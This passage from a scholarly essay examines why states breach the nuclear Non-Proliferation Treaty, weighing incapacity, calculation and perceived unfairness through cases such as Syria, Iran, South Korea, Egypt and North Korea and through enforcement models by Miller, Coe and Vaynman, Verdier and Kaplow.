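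Syria denied for years that the building Israel bombed in 2007 was a reactor. Goldschmidt noted that soon after the IAEA asked for access to suspected locations, Syria cleared and landscaped ground and removed large containers. The IAEA's Board found Syria in noncompliance in 2011 and reported it to the Security Council, which took no action.

Much better evidence emerged after the fall of Bashar al-Assad's government. In July 2026 the new Syrian authorities told the agency about another undeclared site, which inspectors visited in August. They had to break down walls and squeeze through narrow passages to reach the uranium, according to Antena 3's *Regimul Assad construia în Siria un reactor nuclear*. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN report says Syria was building nuclear reactor* reported that they found about 73 tons of natural uranium metal, including 55 tons of fuel rods. The agency's head,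 Rafael Grossi, declined to judge Syria's intentions for the reactor, but said that Syria had never declared it and had always denied it. The walled-up fuel rods are hard to explain as the result of a misunderstanding.

### Iran's second finding

The Board's finding against Iran in June 2025 concerned other sites. In 2018 Israel publicly accused Iran of keeping a secret nuclear warehouse at Turquzabad, near Tehran. Inspectors visited Turquzabad and two other undeclared sites in 2019 and 2020 and found man-made uranium particles at all three, according to the IAEA (2025). Iran had already extensively cleaned a fourth site, Lavisan-Shian.

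The IAEA Board gave its reasons in the resolution *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). The agency had concluded that the sites were part of an undeclared, structured programme that lasted until the early 2000s. Iran had kept nuclear material or heavily contaminated equipment from the programme at Turquzabad from 2009 to 2018 and then moved it, and the agency does not know where. The Board also cited "extensive sanitization and the provision of inaccurate explanations". DW reported that three members opposed the resolution and eleven abstained. The case for calculation rests on the inspectors' evidence, because a vote can't establish what Iranian officials knew.

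In a reply that the IAEA circulated, Iran said its security services had found further clues that sabotage or another malicious act had contaminated the sites. Sabotage might explain stray particles, but it would not explain why Iran cleaned one site and emptied another.

Iran correctly pointed out that the NPT does not forbid enriching uranium to 60 percent. The Board expressed concern about that uranium but based its finding on the undeclared sites. Iran and the Board also have a real dispute over modified Code 3.1, which requires a state to tell the agency about a nuclear facility as soon as it decides to build one. Iran accepted the provision in 2003 and later stopped applying it, while the Board maintains that no state can suspend it alone. This looks like the disagreement over meaning that managerial scholars expect, but years of clarification have not changed either side's position.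 In November 2026 the agency still did not know the exact location of an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran had first mentioned in June 2025, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran tells U.N. nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026).

The American and Israeli attacks gave Iran a much stronger claim of incapacity. In September 2026 its ambassador to the IAEA called safe access to the bombed sites "materially impossible" and said that "performance is currently impossible", according to The Times of Israel's *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council for nuclear ‘non-compliance’*. The attacks can't excuse the breach found in 2025, because that finding came before the bombing and concerned other places. They may excuse some of Iran's later noncompliance, since wrecked plants are dangerous and the fighting had not ended.

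But the Board also demanded complete information on Iran's stocks of nuclear material, in a June 2026 resolution, the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). Iran could at least have stated what it last knew about them. President Masoud Pezeshkian said that Iran would accept verification as part of a diplomatic agreement, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). Iran therefore seems to be withholding some cooperation to gain leverage in negotiations, even if it cannot provide the rest.

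### South Korea and Egypt

In 2004 South Korea told the agency that scientists at a state research institute had enriched uranium and separated plutonium without reporting it. The government said it had not authorised the laboratory-scale experiments and had learned of them only in June 2004, while preparing its first declaration under the Additional Protocol. If that is true, the scientists acted knowingly and the state's failure was that it did not control them.

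Goldschmidt was less trusting and thought some of South Korea's early actions could be read as attempts to conceal past failures. A hostile account, Global Issues' *The Week the IAEA Applied a Nuclear Double Standard* (2009), cites a Washington Post report that South Korean officials pressed the IAEA's head to leave the enrichment out of his report and threatened his re-election. If they did, they understood by late 2004 how serious the matter was, but this is weak evidence of what the government knew when the experiments took place.

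In November 2004 the IAEA Board expressed "serious concern" about South Korea's undeclared nuclear experiments but made no formal finding of noncompliance. It cited South Korea's cooperation, the small quantities of nuclear material and the lack of any sign that the experiments had continued. Goldschmidt thought politics also played a dominant part, because the Board had not yet made a finding against Iran for much worse violations and South Korea was taking part in the talks on North Korea's withdrawal from the NPT.

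Egypt's breaches are the most likely to have come from confusion. Egypt failed to declare 67 kilograms of imported uranium tetrafluoride, 3 kilograms of uranium metal and some fuel rods containing uranium enriched to 10 percent. It also failed to declare experiments in which scientists irradiated and dissolved uranium and thorium. Egypt said its obligations had been unclear, particularly for small amounts used in research. Its scientists had published some of these experiments, which a government running a secret programme would be unlikely to allow.

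Goldschmidt called this a weak excuse. Some of the undeclared experiments took place between 1990 and 2003, in three laboratories that Egypt had not declared, and some of the work was unpublished. He nevertheless accepted that neither Egypt nor South Korea showed any sign of military involvement or a policy of concealment. The Board discussed Egypt in 2005 and again made no formal finding. The agency then stopped covering Egypt in its annual reports, although inspectors had not announced that they had finished checking the country's declarations.

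Kaplow (2015) found leniency towards well-embedded members, a pattern that fits South Korea better than Egypt, because South Korea had accepted the Additional Protocol and Egypt had not. The leniency also caused problems. Goldschmidt complained that 35 years after the IAEA adopted its model safeguards agreement, people still disputed the meaning of "noncompliance", and Iran exploited the inconsistency in its own defence. This ambiguity concerns how the Board should label a breach, and it does not make it much harder to know that a state must report plutonium.

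### The lapses that never become cases

Most failures never reach the Board as separate cases. The agency's staff describe them in a yearly safeguards report that goes to member governments but not to the public. The failures include late access for inspectors, cameras and seals that give no clear result, and material left unexplained by the accounts.

Many nuclear breaches are probably failures of capacity. In a small state, the office that files nuclear declarations may consist of a few officials who also license hospital radiation equipment. In 2020 the IAEA launched a programme, COMPASS, to give such offices training and equipment, which suggests it did not think most late declarations were deliberate.

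Accounting can go wrong in rich countries too. In 2003 Japan disclosed that its Tokai plant, which separated plutonium from spent fuel, had produced about 200 kilograms less plutonium over 25 years than expected from its records. The IAEA's benchmark for one plutonium weapon is 8 kilograms. Officials attributed most of the gap to plutonium that had gone into the waste and to overestimates of how much the fuel had contained.

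Outdated arrangements are another weakness. From the 1970s the agency offered states with little or no nuclear material a *small quantities protocol*, which suspended most reporting and inspection. In 2005 the Board decided that this left inspectors unable to check that these states had so little material, and it adopted stricter terms. But each state has to agree to the change, and some still have not. They aren't in breach, and many may simply have put off the paperwork. That explanation is less likely for Saudi Arabia, which spent years building its first research reactor under the old terms and kept them until 2024.

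| Case | Formal finding | Most likely cause | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, secret enrichment and plutonium work | 1991 | Calculation | Very strong |
| Romania, plutonium separation | 1992 | Calculation | Moderate |
| North Korea, false account of its plutonium | 1993 | Calculation | Strong |
| Libya, secret weapons programme | 2004 | Calculation | Very strong, as Libya admitted it |
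| Iran, undeclared enrichment work | 2005 | Calculation | Strong |
| Syria, undeclared reactor | 2011 | Calculation | Very strong since 2026 |
| Iran, undeclared sites | 2025 | Calculation | Strong |
| Iran, bombed sites and missing accounts | None separate from 2025 | Incapacity for some access, calculation for the accounts | Moderate |
| South Korea, laboratory experiments | None | Calculation by the scientists; incapacity if the government did not know | Weak |
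| Egypt, undeclared material and experiments | None | Confusion | Weak |
| Late declarations | None | Mostly incapacity | Weak, as the details are confidential |
| Weak accounting | None | Mostly incapacity | Moderate |
| Old small quantities protocols | None, as they are lawful | Mostly incapacity, with some calculation | Weak |

Every formal finding involved a knowing breach, but under the managerial view, innocent cases would be resolved before reaching that stage. If only a tenth of about 180 members filed something late in a given year, that would make 18 innocent lapses, more than all the Board's formal findings since the treaty came into force. The managerial view is therefore very probably right about most nuclear breaches.

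The number of breaches is a poor guide to the danger, however, because one hidden reactor may do more harm to the treaty than a thousand late forms. The states in the formal cases also had enough scientists and money to run secret programmes, so they could have spared the few people needed to report them. Better advice on filling in declarations would not have stopped Iraq or Syria.

### Cheating inside the treaty and staying outside it

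Governments that want nuclear weapons can also refuse to join the NPT. *Disaggregating Noncompliance* (Fuhrmann and Berejikian, 2012) distinguished *predation*, or cheating as a member, from *abstention*, or pursuing the weapons from outside, and argued that democracies seeking a bomb are more likely to abstain. India and Israel, both democracies, stayed out, while all six governments behind the breaches in the formal cases were authoritarian.

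Confusion does not easily explain the pattern. A government that stays out to keep the option of a bomb understands the treaty well, and there is no obvious reason why dictatorships would find the text less clear. But the sample is small, and timing may explain part of the pattern. India and Israel already had advanced nuclear programmes when the treaty opened for signature, whereas several of the states that cheated joined early and began or expanded their secret work later.

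Abstention fits one part of the managerial argument, because some governments decline to make a promise they don't intend to keep. Predation fits less well, because the Chayeses presumed that a state which signs a treaty generally means to comply, and a government that wants a bomb can use this presumption as cover.

### When informed states keep quiet

The managerial remedy for a hidden breach is to publicize it and ask for an explanation. Carnegie and Carson's *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* (2018) argues that publicity can make other states more likely to break the rule. If a government learns that many others are cheating, it may expect less disapproval for doing the same. If it learns that a rival is building a bomb, it may want one for protection.

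The model has a possible violator, a well-informed enforcer such as the United States, and a neighbour that can't see what the violator is doing.

1. The possible violator decides whether to break the rule, and the enforcer observes its choice.
2. If there is a violation, the enforcer publicises it or hides it.
3. If the enforcer publicises it, the violator either stops or carries on and takes the punishment.
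4. The neighbour decides whether to break the rule too.

The enforcer does best to hide a violation when it can't make the violator stop and learning of it would lead the neighbour to violate too. Otherwise, the enforcer does better to disclose the violation.

The neighbour understands this, so it can't treat silence as proof that nothing is wrong. In a simplified form of their condition, it keeps to the rule when

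p × x > (1 − p) × (1 − q) × y

Here p is the chance that the other state has too little interest in a bomb to seek one, and q is the chance that the enforcer could stop a state that did. The neighbour gains x by complying if the other state is innocent, but loses y by complying if that state is secretly arming. If q is one half, x is 1 and y is 4, the neighbour complies only if p is above two-thirds. If p is one half, the neighbour arms, even though there may be no violation. Hiding violations can therefore protect a regime for a time while making its members more suspicious.

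Carnegie and Carson used declassified American documents to test the enforcer's side of this. They concluded that the United States hid what it knew about Israel, India, Pakistan, South Africa and, before 1990, Iraq, in each case thinking that the programme was very hard to stop and that other states might respond with their own. American officials feared that public knowledge of Israel's weapons would lead Arab states to seek a bomb or Soviet nuclear protection, and might influence India, Japan and Sweden. Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, wrote in 1969 that "public knowledge is almost as dangerous as possession itself."

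American officials also thought pressure would not stop Brazil's programme, but they did not expect Argentina, Brazil's main rival, to respond by building a bomb, and they made no effort to hide what they knew.

A simpler explanation is that the United States protected its friends. Carnegie and Carson reply that India and Iraq were not American allies. That reply is stronger for India than for Iraq, which the United States supported in its war with Iran during the 1980s. Iraq was also the only one of the five that belonged to the NPT at the time, so the other four did not breach it, even if American officials thought they were damaging the wider norm.

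Still, even one hidden violation by a member is a problem for the managerial process, which can't begin until someone raises the matter. The process will tend to miss the breaches that are hardest to reverse and most likely to spread, because governments that know about a breach have the most reason to hide those. The public record may also omit breaches, making the regime look more successful than it is. Stronger inspections since the 1990s have probably made it harder for governments to hide what they know, since the IAEA is less free than a single state to keep its findings quiet.

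Exposing a breach can also lead to repairs to the regime. Smetana and O’Mahoney (2022), in *NPT as an Antifragile System*, question the assumption that violations only weaken the regime. The discovery of Iraq's programme, for example, led to the Additional Protocol. Publicity carries little risk when the breach is minor, since a neighbour's late declaration will not lead a government to build a bomb. Goldschmidt reported that naming uncooperative states in the agency's yearly report had often had a positive effect, though he gave no count.

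### What would settle the question

The most useful evidence would be the IAEA's old yearly reports. If the agency released those from, say, the 1980s and 1990s, researchers could classify each lapse without knowing which state had committed it, then check how many states corrected the problem after a reminder or technical help. They could also check whether states later found to have secret programmes had more of these small lapses beforehand. If so, some failures that look like incapacity were probably early signs of calculation.

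For the serious cases, researchers need records of what officials knew at the time. Romania and Syria disclosed more after their governments fell, and a few Egyptian or South Korean files from the years of the experiments could help classify those cases more than rereading the Board's statements. An order to hide the work from inspectors would point to calculation, while evidence that officials honestly disagreed about whether they had to report it would support Egypt's explanation.

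## Which states do threats and penalties restrain?

The governments behind the serious nuclear breaches understood the rule and broke it even though discovery could bring sanctions or an attack. A threat that works prevents the breach, so these cases, which seem to count against the enforcement view, are not enough to judge it. We also have to look at governments that wanted a bomb but held back, and ask what they stood to lose.

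### Sanctions that work before anyone imposes them

The political scientist Nicholas Miller argued in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* that sanctions look useless because their successes are hidden. Before the mid-1970s, the United States did not consistently punish countries that sought nuclear weapons. Congress then began passing laws that made penalties mandatory. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2023), a president with reliable information about a violation can't simply decline to apply them. One of these laws, the Glenn Amendment, cuts off a wide range of aid and trade to any country outside the five recognised nuclear powers that explodes a nuclear device.

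Miller claimed that since the late 1970s sanctions have not stopped weapons programmes that were already running, but have deterred other governments from starting one. To see how both can be true, suppose ten governments want a bomb. Eight depend heavily on American trade and protection, and two do not. If nobody expects sanctions, all ten start programmes, and when sanctions arrive the eight give in, so sanctions succeed 80 percent of the time. Once everyone expects sanctions, the eight never start. Only the other two do, and they can bear the penalty, so the success rate falls to zero even though there are two programmes instead of ten.

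Miller tested the argument on a global sample of countries from 1950 to 2000, a new data set of American nonproliferation sanctions, and the histories of the South Korean and Taiwanese nuclear programmes. He treated a country's vulnerability as its economic and security dependence on the United States, and the article cites figures on trade and on American troops stationed abroad. As he expected, he found that since the late 1970s only insulated, inward-looking governments have pursued nuclear weapons and ended up under sanctions. Brown University's profile of his research, *Nicholas Miller*, reports that nearly a dozen countries began programmes between 1960 and 1980 and only a couple have done so since.

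Export controls fit the timing just as well. Critics in an H-Diplo/ISSF discussion of Miller's later book pointed out that the Nuclear Suppliers Group began restricting exports in the same years. But export controls should hinder every country that has to import its equipment, while the threat of American sanctions should matter most to countries that depend on the United States. If the number of new programmes fell mainly among dependent countries, as Miller argues, the threat of sanctions probably caused some of the decline.

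Dependence measures more than exposure to American threats, though. A country that relies on American troops also has American protection and may feel less need for a bomb. Protection alone can't explain the change over time, because many of these countries had it in the 1960s too. Miller also expected dependent states to be more sensitive to norms that the United States promotes. If he is right, some of the restraint he found may come from a sense of obligation, but we can't tell how much from his statistics.

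### Threatening an ally

South Korea and Taiwan were not unusual in starting weapons programmes under American protection. Gene Gerzhoy counted 27 countries under American protection during the Cold War, of which 12 explored or pursued nuclear weapons (reviewed in Miller 2016, *Article Review 50*). He argued that a government in a dangerous place can never be sure its protector will still be there in twenty years, so it has reason to want both the alliance and a bomb. He was responding to the many scholars who had assumed that an alliance prevents proliferation by reassuring the weaker partner.

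On his account, the protector has to threaten to abandon its ally if the ally goes ahead with the bomb, and promise to stay if it gives the bomb up. It needs to do both, because a threat without the promise would only confirm the ally's fears, while the promise alone would leave the ally free to take the protection and build the bomb as well. Whether the combination works depends on how badly the ally needs the protector's forces.

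West Germany is Gerzhoy's main case. In the 1950s and 1960s it had about as strong a guarantee as the United States has ever given anyone: a treaty, hundreds of thousands of American soldiers, and American nuclear weapons on its soil to which its own troops had physical access. Its leaders were still interested in having their own bomb, and Gerzhoy found that they backed away only under American threats combined with assurances. The assurances seem to have mattered as much as the threats, because the West German government began to consider getting its own nuclear weapons again when President Johnson's administration dropped the Multilateral Force, a proposed NATO fleet that would have given West Germany a share in controlling nuclear weapons.

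West German conservatives feared that signing the NPT would leave the country "defenseless" against Moscow, according to the National Security Archive. In *Letter, Minister Franz J. Strauss to Chancellor Kurt G. Kiesinger*, the finance minister objected to a treaty "imposed on us" and mentioned an alleged American threat to withhold enriched fuel for reactors. Strauss had heard of the threat second-hand, so the letter is better evidence of what he believed than of what Washington had said. Kiesinger never approved the treaty, and West Germany signed it in November 1969, soon after Willy Brandt replaced him.

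Both chancellors led a country that depended on American protection, so this dependence alone can't explain why one signed the treaty and the other did not. Coercion better explains the earlier decision to give up a national bomb than the later decision to join the treaty.

Miller liked the study but asked why the West German government had not seen the pressure coming, since such a powerful threat should have deterred it from showing any interest in the first place. He suggested that the United States had no reputation for enforcing nonproliferation until the 1970s. That would also explain why South Korea went as far as planning to buy a French plant for separating plutonium. It dropped the plan after the United States threatened to stop deliveries of fuel and equipment for a reactor under construction and promised to keep American troops in the country.

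### Why the superpowers had to act together

The United States could threaten its own allies, but the Soviet Union also had allies and customers. The Wilson Center's *The Federal Republic of Germany and the NPT, 1967-1969* describes how a breakthrough in secret superpower talks in autumn 1966 surprised West German leaders. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman built a theory around this kind of cooperation between the superpowers, which they call collusion.

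Scholars had offered two accounts of the NPT. In one it is a grand bargain that most countries accept because they prefer a world with few nuclear powers. In the other it is a cartel through which the strong keep the weak disarmed. Maddux and Macdonald (2017), in *Article Review Forum 68*, explain how Coe and Vaynman joined the two. The argument runs roughly like this:

1. Most governments will forgo the bomb as long as they expect others to forgo it too.
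2. A few want it whatever others do. If they get it, their neighbours may change their minds.
3. Somebody has to coerce those few, which is expensive. A superpower that does it alone pays the whole bill, and its rival may exploit its restraint. So each will enforce the rule only if the other does.
4. Even together, they can afford to coerce only a small number of countries.
5. When other governments see that the superpowers will stop the determined few, they can comply without being left at a disadvantage.

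Some made-up numbers show why both halves are necessary. Suppose coercing one country takes 2 units of effort, and stopping the spread of nuclear weapons is worth 15 units to each superpower. Coercing ten determined countries would take 20 units, which is too much for one superpower but acceptable if each contributes 10. Coercing forty would take 80, and neither superpower would contribute its share of 40.

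Most states comply willingly and may never be threatened themselves, but they comply partly because they expect the superpowers to threaten others. Enforcement scholars can therefore argue that threats explain some of this compliance. Managerial scholars can reply that the superpowers could not sustain the threats if most governments did not already want to comply.

Alberque (2017) gives good historical evidence that the superpowers colluded over the treaty's text, drafting its central articles in close cooperation so that NATO's existing nuclear arrangements would remain lawful. They also sometimes cooperated on enforcement. In 1977 the Soviet Union told the United States that South Africa seemed to be preparing a nuclear test in the Kalahari desert, and Western governments pressed South Africa to stop. It did not test, but it went on to build its six bombs.

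Coe and Vaynman also collected data on how the superpowers reacted when countries refused to join the NPT or broke its rules. They report that the reactions fit their theory and conclude that the regime has substantially reduced proliferation. The reactions are evidence that the superpowers tried to enforce the treaty, but more evidence is needed to show that other countries complied because of that enforcement.

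It is less clear why the superpowers began to collude. Coe and Vaynman think they learned from experience, after France and China acquired the bomb and became much more difficult allies. The historian Leopoldo Nuti, a reviewer in the forum, was unconvinced. He thought the Soviet Union worried mainly about West Germany, and that the decisive change came when Soviet missiles could reach the United States and both sides needed to make the Cold War safer. If Nuti is right, cooperation against proliferation depends more on relations between the great powers than on what they have learned about the bomb.

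### Different deals for different countries

Coe and Vaynman divide countries into a willing majority and a determined few. Verdier (2008), in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime*, adds a group in between, which would join if offered enough in return.

Mexico, Senegal and Morocco had little use for a bomb and ratified the treaty quickly for the benefits it offered. Sweden was a more serious candidate to build one. In 1963 its prime minister, Tage Erlander, told the United States that Sweden could develop its own weapons fairly quickly but did not want to, and that much would depend on whether West Germany got them. A treaty that bound West Germany was therefore a benefit to Sweden in its own right.

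South Korea and Taiwan needed private threats and promises in addition to the treaty. So did Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan, which were left with Soviet nuclear weapons when the Soviet Union broke up and joined the treaty after American mediation and financial help. India, Pakistan and Israel would have demanded more than anyone was willing to offer, and they stayed out.

The private deals saved money. Suppose nine countries would each join for a benefit worth 1, and a tenth wants 20. A single treaty that satisfies all ten has to offer each of them 20, which costs 200. A treaty that offers each country 1, plus a side deal worth 19 for the tenth, costs 29 and takes one extra negotiation. If an eleventh country wants 500, the sponsors do better to leave it out and penalise it.

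Verdier worked out how large the rewards and penalties must be. Each country has one rival. It loses z if the rival arms and it does not, while building a bomb costs it c. The great powers offer a reward a for joining, impose a penalty d for staying out, and impose a penalty s on a member that they catch cheating. A cheat escapes with probability q, and then keeps the reward. In the case that Verdier thought closest to the NPT, the country joins and complies if

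a = z − c − d

s = (z − c) × q / (1 − q) + d

The table applies these formulas to invented values, with the cost of a bomb (c) fixed at 4.

| Intensity of the rivalry (z) | Chance that a cheat escapes (q) | Penalty for staying out (d) | Reward needed (a) | Penalty needed for cheating (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| 14 | 0.5 | 2 | 8 | 12 |
| 14 | 0.8 | 2 | 8 | 42 |
| 14 | 0.5 | 5 | 5 | 15 |

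When rivalry is fiercer, the great powers must offer a larger reward for joining and threaten a harsher penalty for cheating. Weak inspection requires a much harsher penalty for cheating. More surprisingly, the last row shows that a harsher penalty for staying out lets the great powers offer a smaller reward but requires a harsher penalty for cheating, because it pushes in a member that would rather stay out. This may partly explain why the NPT ended up with members like Iraq and Libya.

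Verdier reports that, in the historical data too, a country's burden of compliance is related to the extra rewards and threats it received and to whether it joined. But the model assumes that the great powers know how badly each country wants a bomb, which a government with a secret programme hides. It also treats the great powers as a single actor, so it assumes that Coe and Vaynman's problem has already been solved.

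### Who gets punished

The penalty for cheating varies a lot between countries. In *Selective Enforcement and Revealed Preferences in International Security Organizations*, the political scientist Jeffrey Kaplow studied which countries others punished for seeking nuclear weapons. He counted eighteen countries outside the five recognised powers that had sought such weapons since 1940, nine of them while NPT members.

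He paired every country that had nuclear weapons or a weapons programme with every potential punisher, for each year from 1957 to 2001, which gave more than 30,000 observations. Governments threatened or imposed sanctions in only about 0.6 percent of them, and considered or carried out an attack on nuclear facilities in about 0.1 percent. He then scored each country's support for nonproliferation by which of 22 nuclear agreements it had joined, giving more weight to the agreements that revealed most about a country's preferences.

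Among the pairs where punishment was a realistic prospect, countries with fairly high scores were about 9 percentage points less likely to face sanctions than countries with fairly low scores, and about 10 points less likely to have another country consider attacking them.

Membership of the NPT itself had the opposite effect. In one of his models, it roughly quadruples the odds of sanctions, other things being equal, while joining all of the available agreements rather than none cuts the odds to about a quarter. Violators that belonged to the NPT and few other agreements were the most likely to be sanctioned. So the treaty seems to expose its members to harsher penalties, as enforcement scholars would hope, but a government can offset much of the risk by joining other agreements.

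These results cover few events. When Kaplow counted only attacks that took place, he found no significant relationship, so we can't learn much from his paper about which countries get attacked. His count of sanctions includes only those meant to deny a country strategic materials, so it might omit private warnings to allies, like those Gerzhoy studied.

Threats and penalties also restrain a state less when it is a friend of the state that would punish it. The United States tried to prevent Israel, South Africa and Pakistan from building nuclear weapons, then settled for persuading them to keep the weapons hidden and untested. Its sanctions laws were already in force when the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, but it then needed Pakistan's help. Harold Brown, President Carter's defence secretary, said that the United States still objected to the nuclear programme but "we will now set that aside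 for the time being". The historian Hal Brands quotes the remark in his review, in the same forum as Maddux and Macdonald. The United States imposed sanctions on India and Pakistan after both tested weapons in 1998, but lifted most of them in 2001, when it again wanted Pakistan's help in Afghanistan.

A government deciding whether to build a bomb will give more weight to what it would lose itself than to the average penalty. Pakistan's leaders could reasonably guess that their country was too useful to the United States to be punished for long. South Korea was useful too, but it couldn't do without American troops, so the American threat worked without being carried out.

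### When giving up the bomb brings no relief

A country that is already under heavy sanctions, or expects to be attacked whatever it does, has little to lose by cheating. The deterrence condition depends on how much worse a government fares if it cheats than if it complies. If cheating brings harm of 10 but compliance still brings harm of 8, only the difference of 2 deters the government from cheating.

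Miller's *The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2019), an essay for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, lists four countries that the United States punished after they had limited their nuclear programmes, including Iraq, Libya and Iran. Iraq dismantled its weapons programmes after the 1991 war, but the sanctions stayed, and in 2003 the United States overthrew its government. Libya gave up its programme in return for sanctions relief and informal assurances, and eight years later the United States backed the NATO air campaign that helped topple Muammar Qaddafi. Iran accepted limits in a 2015 deal with six powers, but in 2018 President Trump left the deal and reimposed sanctions, despite evidence that Iran was complying.

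The fourth, North Korea, froze its plutonium programme for eight years under the 1994 Agreed Framework, while the United States repeatedly delayed the promised benefits, including sanctions relief. North Korea broke the spirit of the deal by starting a secret enrichment programme, and the United States abandoned the deal in 2002.

North Korea expelled the inspectors and announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the NPT. It claimed it needed to give only one day's notice instead of three months', because it had suspended its 1993 withdrawal the day before it was due to take effect. Other members have never agreed on whether the withdrawal was valid. The IAEA's Board reported North Korea to the Security Council, which imposed no sanctions until after the country's first nuclear test in October 2006.

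Miller's theory explains the North Korean case well. North Korea traded very little with the United States and hosted no American troops, so American sanctions could take little away. China could have taken away a great deal, but it feared a collapse on its border. Harsher sanctions since 2006 have not reversed the programme either. By 2018 most nuclear experts, including Miller, thought it was too late to persuade North Korea to disarm, according to a roundtable published by H-Diplo/ISSF.

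A fair test of the theory requires measuring a country's insulation before its government decides, because any failure could be labelled "insulated" afterwards. This is possible for North Korea, whose isolation was obvious long before 2003. The theory explains the eight years of the freeze less well. North Korea limited its plutonium programme in exchange for fuel, reactors and better relations, so it was open to offers even when sanctions had little effect on it.

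Qaddafi is one of Miller's weaker examples, because NATO attacked him for attacking his own people during an uprising and had no nuclear reason to do so. But a government with a nuclear programme may care more about what happened to him than about why. Miller recommended that presidents and Congress consult each other more closely on nuclear deals, that sanctions relief be quick and valuable, and that the United States sometimes lift other sanctions too instead of waiting for a country to change its behaviour on every issue.

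### Iran after the bombing

Iran's conduct before 2025 gives some support to the enforcement view. American intelligence agencies judged in 2007 that Iran had halted its weapons programme in 2003, mainly because of international pressure. Shortly before the halt, Iran's secret plant at Natanz had come to light and the United States had invaded neighbouring Iraq. The 2015 nuclear deal also followed years of severe sanctions, although both sides made large concessions.

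The attacks that began in June 2025 were different because they were meant to destroy the programme, not just to discourage Iran from continuing it. Wrecked centrifuges can't enrich uranium, whatever Iran's leaders want. But the attacks also meant that outsiders knew much less about the programme, because the inspectors left and Iran was still telling the agency in November 2026 that monitoring could not proceed.

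The deterrence condition multiplies the penalty by the chance of detection, and force can raise the penalty while making detection less likely. Suppose that before the attacks Iran faced a penalty of 10 and an 80 percent chance of being caught, so the expected penalty was 8. If the attacks doubled the penalty to 20 but cut the chance of detection to 30 percent, the expected penalty fell to 6. Nobody knows the real figures, and Israeli and American intelligence evidently learned a lot about Iran without the inspectors' help. But a government that hopes to deter Iran with further strikes still needs to know what to strike.

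Iran has not left the treaty or tested a weapon, and an enforcement scholar can fairly argue that fear of a worse attack may be one reason. Iran's restraint is weak evidence for deterrence, though, because Iran may also be too damaged to build a bomb, or may be saving the threat of withdrawal for negotiations. It is also unclear what Iran could have done to avoid the attacks, since governments were still negotiating about its enrichment when the bombing began.

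Managerial scholars can point to the lost inspections as the kind of damage they warned about, but they can't claim that patience would have solved the problem, since the agency had been asking about the undeclared sites for about six years. The legitimacy view gets some support from the fact that one attacker was among the five recognised nuclear powers, the other had never joined the treaty, and neither had Security Council approval. Iranian hardliners who want to leave the treaty have cited its inequality. But they already disliked the treaty, and by November 2026 Iran hadn't withdrawn.

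Other governments may draw different lessons from Iran and North Korea. Iran let inspectors into its declared plants, which were later bombed, while North Korea built its weapons first and has not been bombed. A government that fears the United States could conclude that the dangerous time is before the first test, and that it should move fast and hide its work well. One that depends on the United States might conclude that it should not start. Miller's distinction between these two kinds of country predicts both reactions, and it will take some years to see whether either happens.

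### Whether the great powers still cooperate

In her review of Coe and Vaynman's theory, Macdonald asked what would happen if the United States no longer wanted to bear the burden of enforcement, and whether China would collude as the Soviet Union had. Coe and Vaynman built the theory around two superpowers, and it does not settle either question.

A recent Quincy Institute brief, *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* (Petrovics 2026), argues that cooperation between the superpowers supported the whole nonproliferation regime, and that their growing rivalry is now eroding it. It warns that a three-way arms race between the United States, Russia and China could set off unchecked proliferation elsewhere. The brief recommends that the United States accept Russia's offer to extend the New START limits for a year, revive its hotlines with Moscow and Beijing,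 and open three-way talks on capping some weapons at equal numbers. The modesty of these proposals suggests how little cooperation was left to build on.

The votes on Iran also support this. In 2006 Russia and China both supported reporting Iran to the Security Council, but they were among the three IAEA Board members that opposed the 2025 finding. They may still not want Iran to have a bomb, but think the United States cares enough to handle enforcement without their help. In Coe and Vaynman's account, the superpowers had to overcome the same temptation to leave enforcement to each other.

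The United States may also be less able to act alone. Bell and two colleagues (2023) traced its past success partly to its military, economic and nuclear-industrial power, and partly to consensus between its political parties, which made American promises believable from one president to the next. The parties' consensus had already broken down over the Iran deal.

The threats should still work best on allies, because they have the most to lose. But in Gerzhoy's account, the ally must believe the promise as well as the threat. South Korea is the obvious country to watch, since polls there regularly find majority support for a national bomb. In the 1970s the United States could offer to keep its troops there in return for restraint. That offer would matter much less to a government that already expected the troops to leave.

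## What perceived unfairness costs the nonproliferation regime

Most NPT members don't want nuclear weapons, and no great power needs to threaten them to keep them from building any. But the regime still depends on them to keep the ban, and they decide whether to accept tighter inspections and how seriously to apply sanctions against a country that cheats. Many of them call the treaty discriminatory. If the legitimacy view is right, that belief should make them do less for the regime, and the loss should be observable.

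Tannenwald's *Justice and Fairness in the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2013) sets out four complaints. Some states have nuclear weapons or an ally's nuclear protection, while the rest have neither. The IAEA checks that members without nuclear weapons are not building them, but no agency checks whether the five nuclear-weapon states recognized by the treaty are disarming. Inspections are compulsory for members without the weapons and voluntary for the five. Exporters have also been narrowing the right to peaceful technology by pressing countries not to enrich uranium. She thought all four came from the same disappointment, because members had accepted the inequality as temporary and now suspected it was permanent.

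The German political scientist Harald Müller made a broader case in the Hiroshima Report (2013), pointing out that brain research, child psychology, experimental economics and other fields have found that people care about justice. But governments may behave differently from people, so these findings, like Tyler's research on drivers and the police, may not apply to them.

### The exemption for India

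In July 2005 President George W. Bush agreed to open nuclear trade with India, although India had nuclear weapons and had not joined the NPT. India promised to separate its civilian nuclear plants from its military ones and put the civilian ones under safeguards. It could keep its weapons and make more. The deal broke the Nuclear Suppliers Group's rule against supplying countries that kept some plants closed to inspectors, so the group made an exception for India in September 2008.

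The exemption made the regime less coherent in Franck's sense, because India received much of what other countries had got for agreeing not to build nuclear weapons. But Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, supported the deal because it brought more plants under inspection. Indian leaders thought it corrected an injustice, since the treaty had denied their country the rights it gave the five recognized nuclear powers.

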